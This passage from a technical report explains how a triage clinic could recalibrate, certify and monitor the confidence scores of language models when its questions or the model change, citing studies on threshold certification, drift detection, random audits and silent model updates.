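$$\mathrm{logit}(p') = \mathrm{logit}(p) + \delta.$$

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses this correction as a final step and argues that it is often enough, because many shifts mainly make questions a little harder. Suppose half of a model's answers score 0.95 and half score 0.80, but only 70% of the answers to the new questions are right. Subtracting about 1.19 from the log-odds of each score brings the average down to 70%, turning 0.95 into 0.85 and 0.80 into 0.55. A clinic with a threshold of 0.90 would accept half of the answers before the correction and none after it.

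The clinic still needs a way to estimate the 70%. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) adjusts a network's accuracy on labelled old data to estimate its accuracy on the new data, then fits the network's confidence to that estimate. This worked better than reweighting on several standard data sets. But the estimate can be wrong because the new data has no labels, and if it is too high, the corrected confidence scores will tend to be too high as well.

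A correction fitted on one set of questions may not work on another without adjustment. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits Platt scaling on each of three question sets and applies it to the others. Scores based on differences in meaning among sampled answers carried over best. Occasionally a correction from another set beat the set's own. This happened when the new set's miscalibration was too weak to learn from and ran in the same direction as the old set's. Large shifts are riskier. In tests on image classifiers, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that standard corrections helped when the images were mildly degraded, but could leave confidence worse calibrated than no correction when the damage was severe.

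### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Zollo and colleagues' method for recalibrating token probabilities without labels, described earlier, is called *BASC*. It assumes that a model's agreement with itself tracks correctness. Let $S$ be the chance that another response to the same question would match the first one. Measuring $S$ for one question takes many samples. But with one extra response per question, the share of matches among questions with similar confidence scores estimates their average $S$. BASC fits a rising step function to these matches and uses it to convert scores into confidence.

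For answers with a given confidence, the calibration error then has two possible sources:

$$|\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}| \le |\bar S - \text{confidence}| + |\text{accuracy} - \bar S|,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average agreement among those answers. BASC reduces the first term. It can't reduce the second, which is large when a model repeats the same mistake.

The fuller version of BASC first trains a probe on the model's hidden state to predict whether a second response will match. Zollo and colleagues fitted both versions on 400 questions with two responses each, after which each new question needed only one response. They then tested both versions on questions in a different language or from a different mathematics or general-knowledge set. The language tests used mathematics problems in eight languages, some for fitting and others for testing. The table gives the average expected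 calibration error (ECE) on the new questions.

| Confidence score | New languages | New mathematics set | New general-knowledge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a probe | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

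BASC with a probe had roughly half the error of token probability across languages and general-knowledge sets, but was hardly better between mathematics sets. Agreement among 100 samples performed best throughout. This method has no fitted correction that could become outdated, but it requires generating 100 responses for every question.

Instead of reusing a version of BASC fitted to other data, a clinic could collect second responses to a few hundred of its new messages and refit the method on those, because fitting requires no right answers. When the fitting and test questions came from the same set, the version with a probe had an average ECE of 0.083. A variant that uses a separate small model to process the text did equally well, so the method also works for closed models, whose internals are hidden. All these tests used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and questions with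 short answers, whereas triage advice is often long and conditional.

Confidence can also be compared, without labels, with that of the *base model*, the text predictor from which developers make an assistant. Post-training often damages calibration, so the base model's confidence may be more accurate. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* chooses a temperature that matches the assistant's confidence to the base model's, using only questions on which the two give the same answer. Including the others would make the temperature too high and the assistant underconfident. *BaseCal* (2026) maps the assistant's hidden states back to those of the base model and uses them to calculate confidence. Across five data sets, its ECE was 42.9% lower on average than that of the best competing label-free methods. But Zollo and colleagues found that confidence from base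 models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested, so whether the base model is a better reference seems to depend on the kind of model.

### Training for calibration on other questions

CALIBER, a training method from Finlay and colleagues, uses labels, but none from the new questions. They trained two Cohere models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested them on GPQA (hard science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong). In the table, "before" is the model before any calibration training, and the AUROC is for the trained model.

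| Model and question set | Right after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
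| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Some of the improvement clearly carried over. On SimpleQA, the larger model's average confidence fell from about 92% before training, when it was right 3.6% of the time, to at most about 45% afterwards. That is still far too high for a model that is nearly always wrong, but a system with a high threshold would probably have deferred many more of its answers. On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093, but its AUROC of 0.585 means it would give a staged system little help in choosing which answers to defer.

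CALIBER trains the confidence a model states before reasoning to match the share of several attempts that succeed, and the confidence it states afterwards to match whether the particular answer is right. When Finlay and colleagues swapped these targets, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics improved slightly, to 0.024. But ECE was worse for both models on all three unfamiliar sets, rising from 0.296 to 0.529 for the smaller model on SimpleQA. A developer who compared the versions of the smaller model only on familiar questions would therefore have chosen the one that was worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

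This method requires retraining the model, which a clinic can do only if the weights are open. None of the three test sets consists of patients' messages, so the results give a reason to try such training in medicine but don't show that it works there.

### A threshold carried to new videos

When the type of question changes, a confidence score can still rank cases correctly even if the threshold set on it no longer works. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about a video while it is still playing. They trained a probe on a model's hidden state to estimate whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer. A triage system has a similar task when it decides whether a message contains enough information to settle the case.

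The probe was fitted on one collection of videos and applied unchanged to 42 videos from another. Its AUROC for telling "ready" from "not ready" was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe fitted on the new collection, so most of its ability to rank segments carried over. The original threshold transferred poorly, classing 99.3% of the new video segments as ready, and only 13.8% of these verdicts were right. A threshold chosen on the new videos was right 86.8% of the time, barely better than the roughly 86% from answering "not ready" every time.

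A drift test would have caught this failure immediately, because the system suddenly accepted almost everything. Finding the right threshold is harder. As a quick fix, a clinic could move the threshold until the system accepts its usual share of cases, which requires no labels. But that works only if the share of cases that should be accepted has stayed the same, and the scores alone can't show whether it has. When Ben-Ami and colleagues instead chose the threshold using labelled segments from eight of the new videos, without changing the probe, accuracy rose to 86.5%.

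## Checking calibration with locally labelled cases

A clinic can choose a new threshold from labelled cases, as Ben-Ami and colleagues did. Nurses or physicians would first decide the right urgency level for a few hundred of the clinic's own messages. The clinic also has to show that the threshold is safe, which is harder because thresholds tend to look better on the cases used to choose them than on later ones.

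### Certifying a threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for choosing a confidence threshold and bounding its error rate with the same batch of labelled cases. The clinic lists candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each candidate, it counts the labelled answers that the threshold would accept and the errors among them, then uses these counts to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. It adopts the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the clinic's tolerance.

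For $k$ errors among $n$ accepted answers, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give the bound as

$$B = \mathrm{BetaInv}\big(1-\delta/K;\; k+1,\; n-k\big),$$

where $\mathrm{BetaInv}$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, $K$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the chance of a mistaken certificate that the clinic will put up with. $B$ is the error rate at which a sample of $n$ answers would contain $k$ or fewer errors with a probability of only $\delta/K$. Dividing by $K$ is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, each test at the 5% level could pass an unsafe threshold by luck, and five such tests could do so up to 25% of the time.

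Suppose a clinic labels 500 messages and wants 95% confidence that no more than 10% of accepted answers are wrong. It tests five thresholds, so each test must use a 1% significance level (5% divided by five).

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Bound, corrected | Bound, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 180 | 6 | 3.3% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
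| 0.85 | 260 | 13 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 340 | 24 | 7.1% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

The clinic should choose a confidence threshold of 0.85, which accepts 52% of the messages. If it had relied on the observed error rates, it would have chosen 0.75 and accepted 80%, with a roughly even chance that the true error rate was above 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less conservative correction, *fixed-sequence testing*. The clinic fixes the order of the thresholds beforehand, starting with the one it considers most likely to pass, normally the strictest. It tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The uncorrected bounds apply, so the clinic can use a threshold of 0.80 and accept 68% of the messages.

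Checking a strict tolerance requires many labelled cases. None of the five thresholds in the table passes at a 5% tolerance with the Bonferroni correction, even though the strictest had only one error in 100. With five candidates, a threshold needs at least 90 accepted answers with no errors to pass at 5%, and at least 459 to pass at 1%.

The certificate applies to future messages only if they come from the same population as the labelled ones, an assumption conformal prediction also makes. It limits only the average error rate, so it can't show whether any particular answer is correct.

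### Nine confidence scores on medical images

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how much a hospital could certify this way. They tested five open models that answer questions about images: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-14B, Gemma-3-27B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2. The questions came from the benchmarks SLAKE (X-ray, CT and MRI scans), GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image) and PATH-VQA (pathology slides), and GPT-5-mini marked the answers. None of the questions were about how soon a patient needs care, so the results show what the method can do with imperfect medical confidence scores but are not estimates for triage.

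The researchers tested nine confidence scores. Two came from token probabilities, three from further prompts and four from probes trained on questions about everyday photographs. They used half of each benchmark as locally labelled cases and measured results on the other half. *Certified coverage* is the share of test answers that a certified threshold accepts.

A hospital without any labels could only pick a threshold by convention. With a fixed threshold of 0.8 on two of the probes, more than 20% of accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, probe and benchmark that had any accepted answers. The worst error rate was 72.3%. Without labels, the hospital could not have known which combinations were safe.

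Using the labels to pick the most permissive threshold with an observed error rate of at most 20% was unreliable. Across four of the scores, 14 of the 36 thresholds the researchers chose this way had error rates above 20% on the test questions. Only one of the 20 certified thresholds did, with an error rate of 20.9%.

On SLAKE, the scores with the best ECE and AUROC certified fewer answers than the two token-probability scores. At a 20% tolerance, both token-probability scores certified 11.5% of answers, although their values aren't meant as probabilities. A probe called InternalInspector had the lowest ECE, 0.031, but certified 7.6%. Another probe, BICR, had the highest AUROC, 0.695, but certified only 6.0%. ECE and AUROC average over all answers, whereas certification depends on how few errors there are among the most confident ones.

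### Retraining a probe or setting a threshold

A hospital can use all its labels to certify a threshold, or use some of them to retrain the probe first. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared these options and found that, with 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and a 20% tolerance, retraining BICR on half of the questions and certifying on the other half raised its certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. InternalInspector's coverage rose from 7.7% to 18.4%. On PATH-VQA, they could not certify any coverage without retraining, whichever score they tried, even with 2,500 labels. With retrained BICR, they certified 11.4%.

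These figures pool the answers of five models under one threshold, which no hospital would do. The next table gives each model's results on SLAKE, using BICR at a 20% tolerance. The results are averages over five random draws of the labels, and in some draws nothing passed.

| Model | Right | 500 labels, threshold only | 500 labels, retrained | 1,000 labels, threshold only | 1,000 labels, retrained |
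|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All five pooled | 60.9% | 0% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

Retraining helps a hospital with a single model, but the gain is much smaller than in the pooled results. With 1,000 labels, average coverage rises from 25.4% to 39.9% when the five models are evaluated separately. Much of the pooled gain probably comes from putting the five models' scores on a common scale. When the researchers instead used half the labels for Platt scaling of each model, pooled coverage reached 15.0% without any retraining.

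With fewer labels, retraining the probe can make results worse. At 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B could have settled almost half the questions with its original probe and a certified threshold. After retraining, it could have settled only 5.1%, because retraining used half the labels and left too few for certification. A hospital can try both options on the same labels, but it should then count both sets of thresholds in the correction.

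No threshold passed at a 5% error tolerance for any model, score or number of labels. At 10%, no pooled threshold passed, whether all the labels were used for certification or split evenly, and the best result for a single model was 26.9% coverage. A 20% error rate would be unacceptable for most triage, so on this evidence these models could not have decided any cases on their own under a strict limit. These general-purpose models answered between 31% and 72% of the questions correctly, and a stronger model would presumably do better.

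The same obstacle appears with text. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with at most 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. With 200 labelled questions, three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed at a 20% error tolerance and none passed at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B failed at 10% although it answered 91.8% of the science questions correctly. If 16 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 12% before any correction for multiple tests.

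### What counts as one case

Certificates assume that cases are independent. In the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, all five models answered the same questions, so a hard question could produce five errors at once. Treating each answer as independent would have certified 26.9% of SLAKE answers for BICR instead of 6.0%, and the average error rate per question on the test half would have been 20.9%, above the limit. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image. When the researchers counted images instead of questions, the share of answers certified for BICR fell from 6.8% to zero without retraining and from 37.6% to 30.6% with retraining.

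A clinic has a similar problem if one patient sends six messages about the same rash. For certification, these messages are closer to one case than to six. The clinic can keep one randomly chosen message per patient, or average the errors within each patient before computing the bound.

Retrained probes may also learn less about the patient than their results suggest. A classifier that was given only the question text and category, not the image or the answer, ranked SLAKE answers better than the original BICR probe did (AUROC 0.786 against 0.695). Retrained BICR did better still, at 0.835, and certified nearly three times as many answers as the classifier. But when the researchers replaced GMAI-MMBench images with unrelated photographs, neither the original nor the retrained probes were less confident about the answers that stayed the same. A probe could therefore give an answer a high score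 because the model usually gets such questions right, even when the model has not used the image.

### Guarantees for separate patient groups

An error limit certified for all patients together can hide a high error rate in one group, just as an average calibration error can. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. When the mix of question groups changed, the error rate under a single certified threshold exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials.

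The proposed remedy is to arrange the groups in a tree, from all questions down to narrow groups such as hard questions in one subject, and certify a threshold for each. The correction now divides $\delta$ by the number of groups, and groups with fewer than 30 labelled cases get no threshold of their own. On school science questions, Qwen and Llama stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they settled was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder set, some models deferred every question.

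Under this method, a question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass the threshold of a broader group, where the limit applies only to the average over everyone who reaches that stage. A pregnant patient's message could thus fail the obstetric threshold and go through on the general one, which would worry a clinic. The clinic could remove this fallback and defer such messages, but that would reduce coverage further.

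Getting enough labels is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a clinic wants to certify that the error rate among accepted answers is at most 10% in each of eight groups, with 95% confidence in all eight together. Each group needs at least 49 accepted answers, all correct, even if the clinic tests only one threshold per group. The text-message study had about seven hazards per category. Even seven correct answers out of seven would show only that a category's error rate was below 52%.

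### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A certificate stops being valid when the questions change, so a clinic has to keep checking. If it compares the confidence scores with the latest labelled outcomes each day and investigates any difference significant at $p < 0.05$, it will have a false alarm on about one day in 20, even if calibration never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days, and a year would bring about 18. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not take a real one seriously.

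Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, adapt a tool from factory quality control, the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart. It keeps a running total of the evidence that calibration has gone wrong in a particular way, for example that the odds of an error are twice what the scores imply. If a score implies a chance $q$ that the answer is wrong, the total changes by

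$$W = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{2}{1+q} & \text{if the answer is wrong,}\\[2ex] -\ln(1+q) & \text{if it is right,}\end{cases}$$

and any total below zero goes back to zero. For an answer with a score of 0.95, $q$ is 0.05, so an error adds 0.64 and a right answer subtracts 0.05. About 13 right answers cancel one error. If the scores are calibrated, there are 19 right answers for each error and the total keeps returning to zero. If the odds of an error have doubled, there are only 9.5, and the total climbs.

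The chart raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The researchers recompute this limit for every case by simulating outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at each step at a chosen value. When they set that chance to 0.5%, false alarms came every 205 to 234 steps on average in their tests. That would be far too often for a clinic that labels 60 cases a day. At 0.01%, the clinic would get a false alarm roughly every five and a half months, but real changes would take longer to detect.

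When the researchers doubled the odds of the predicted event, the chart with the 0.5% setting raised an alarm after an average of 37 cases. Their simulated forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When scores are near 0.95, errors are rare, so each case provides less information and moves the total less than half as far on average. A triage system with such scores would probably need 80 or more labelled cases to detect the same change.

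Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a classifier that separated photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. They left birds and aeroplanes out of its training and calibration sets, then made them half of the incoming images. The chart raised an alarm 32 images after this change, even with a false-alarm chance of one in 100,000 per image. Two of the four versions of the chart missed the change because they tested only for miscalibration in the opposite direction. A clinic that can't predict how its scores will fail should therefore run several charts and allow for the extra false alarms.

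### A limit on ever raising a false alarm

A CUSUM chart sets how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. PITMonitor, which Farran (2026) introduces in *When Your Model Stops Working*, caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, typically at 5%. It converts each outcome to a number between 0 and 1 that shows where the outcome fell in the range the model predicted, then ranks that number among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. PITMonitor in effect bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, and raises an alarm if the bets multiply its opening stake by 20. In a stable stream, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that they ever reach that threshold is at most 5%.

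Farran tested the method on a neural network that made numerical predictions from synthetic data, with 2,500 cases before each change and 2,500 after it. The method raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in all the others. On average, it took 77 cases to detect an abrupt change that affected all inputs, 189 to detect a gradual one, and 1,919 to detect one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread.

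The last figure matters most for a clinic, because a new group of patients is a local change. A clinic that labels 60 cases a day would need about a month to reach 1,919. ADWIN, an older detector, needed only 115 cases to detect the same change and raised fewer false alarms in this test, but it has no guarantee over an unlimited period.

PITMonitor detects change, so it does not flag a model that has been overconfident from the start, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves. It also becomes less sensitive after a long stable period. The CUSUM chart looks like the better choice for triage, because the clinic knows which change it fears most, a rise in errors among confident answers. Farran's guarantee would suit a service that runs for years and can tolerate few false alarms. Neither method has been tested on triage messages.

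### Late outcomes

Both monitors require a record of whether each answer was right, which a clinic may get from hospital records weeks later. In the example clinic, the maternity practice added 30 errors a day. If outcomes take 14 days to arrive, about 420 extra wrong answers reach patients before the chart includes any label that could reveal the increase.

A nurse's judgement is available the same day and can serve as a provisional label, but a nurse can make the same mistake as the model. In the faulty insulin example, a nurse who saw only the message would have approved the model's advice, because that advice used to be right. A clinic would benefit from keeping one chart based on nurses' judgements and a second, slower one based on outcomes, such as emergency visits within three days of routine advice.

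### Random audits of accepted answers

The nurses' routine corrections cover only deferred answers. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) estimate the errors among accepted answers by sending each one to a reviewer with a small fixed probability. If the probability is one in ten, each error found counts as ten. The estimated total is then right on average, however the errors are distributed.

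In the illustrative clinic, this means about 60 audits a day on top of the 400 deferrals, which the nurses can manage. On a day with 60 accepted errors, the nurses find about six of them in the audits. An estimate from a single day is typically off by 20 or more errors, so the clinic has to pool several days of audits.

The clinic can work out in advance how many audits it needs. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that selective risk is below 10%.

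- With 200 audits, the upper bound is below 10% if they turn up at most 12 errors.
- If the true error rate is 5%, the clinic has about an 80% chance of passing this test.
- If the rate has risen to 10%, it has about a 3% chance of passing.

At 60 audits a day, this takes a little over three days. The clinic should run the calculation once, at a planned check. Repeating it every evening until it passes would bring back the problem of daily tests.

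Gibbs and colleagues also use the audits to adjust the threshold, aiming for a set share of all the model's errors to escape review. With a target of 20% and one audit in ten, each error that reviewers find among deferred answers lowers the threshold by 0.2 steps, and each error that an audit finds among accepted answers raises it by 8 steps. These changes balance when a fifth of the errors escape. The method assumes nothing about how the questions change, which makes it useful for a clinic with unfamiliar patients.

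Gibbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a step size of 0.05, it puts the escape rate within 10 percentage points of the target after 300 errors, but doesn't limit the rate at all after 20. It also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. The researchers tested the method on harmful requests to chatbots and on text and data labelling, not on clinical cases.

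### Few emergencies

To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, a clinic needs to test it on at least 59 labelled emergencies and find no misses. If emergencies make up 2% of messages, as in the illustrative clinic, it would have to label about 2,950 messages to find that many.

Nurses can find more missed emergencies with the same number of audits if they check high-risk messages more often. Suppose 60 of the 600 accepted messages mention symptoms such as chest pain or trouble breathing, and three of the day's four missed emergencies are among them. The clinic could audit half of these 60 messages and one in 18 of the other 540, still about 60 audits in all. It would then find 1.6 missed emergencies a day on average, compared with 0.4 if it audited one in ten of all messages. To keep the estimated total right on average, the clinic would count each error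 found in the first group as two and each error found in the second as 18. But a single error found in the second group would then add 18 to the day's estimate, and an emergency without any of the listed symptoms would be less likely to be audited.

### Silent model updates

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models under unchanged names. A clinic that accesses a model through a provider's interface may therefore have calibration results for a model it no longer uses, even if its questions have stayed the same.

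Changes to the model are the easiest obstacle to deal with, because the clinic can give the model the same labelled messages every week and compare the answers and scores. Some answers will differ by chance even if the model hasn't changed. Kaplan recommends measuring this noise with a *null test*, which compares two runs of an unchanged model. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that Kaplan cites, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

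If two runs on the day of certification give different answers to ten of 200 stored messages (5%), later runs should usually differ from the first on between four and 16. A week with 25 changed answers would be strong evidence that the model had changed. The clinic should also compare the confidence scores, since an update could leave every answer unchanged and still make the old threshold too lenient. Kaplan designed the method to detect harmful tendencies, but the logic of the null test also applies to loss of calibration.

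### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, the clinic should stop relying on the certificate and first protect patients while staff look for the cause. If the errors come from a recognisable group, the clinic can defer all of that group's messages to nurses. In the illustrative clinic, deferring all 200 maternity messages leaves the nurses time for only about 30 other reviews a day, so the random audits would have to drop temporarily from 60 to 30.

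Rerunning the stored messages helps locate the cause. If the model now answers them differently, the provider has probably updated it, and the clinic can return to the earlier version if the provider still offers it. If the answers are unchanged, label-free detectors can show whether the incoming messages have changed. If neither the model nor the messages seem different, the right answers may have changed, as they would after a new guideline or a faulty batch of insulin. Staff then have to read the errors and look for what the patients have in common. They should also check how the labels were made, because a new nurse with stricter standards can trigger the same alarm.

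Recalibrating the scores on recent cases is the quickest fix, but Franck and colleagues advise against doing only this because it leaves the reason for the change unknown.

Before the system resumes deciding the affected cases, the clinic needs a new certificate based on labels collected after the change. Deferring all maternity messages to the nurses produces 200 of these labels a day as a by-product, so collecting a set of 500 takes two and a half days. If no threshold passes, the nurses should keep handling the maternity messages.

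The clinic also has to go back to the patients it has already advised. PITMonitor estimates when a change began. In Farran's tests, its estimate was off by one to seven cases on average when the change affected all inputs, but by more than 1,800 when the change was local, so for a new maternity practice the clinic would do better to use the date of the takeover. If the alarm came three days after the takeover, the system would have accepted 360 maternity answers, about 108 of them wrong, and a nurse would need to reread all 360.
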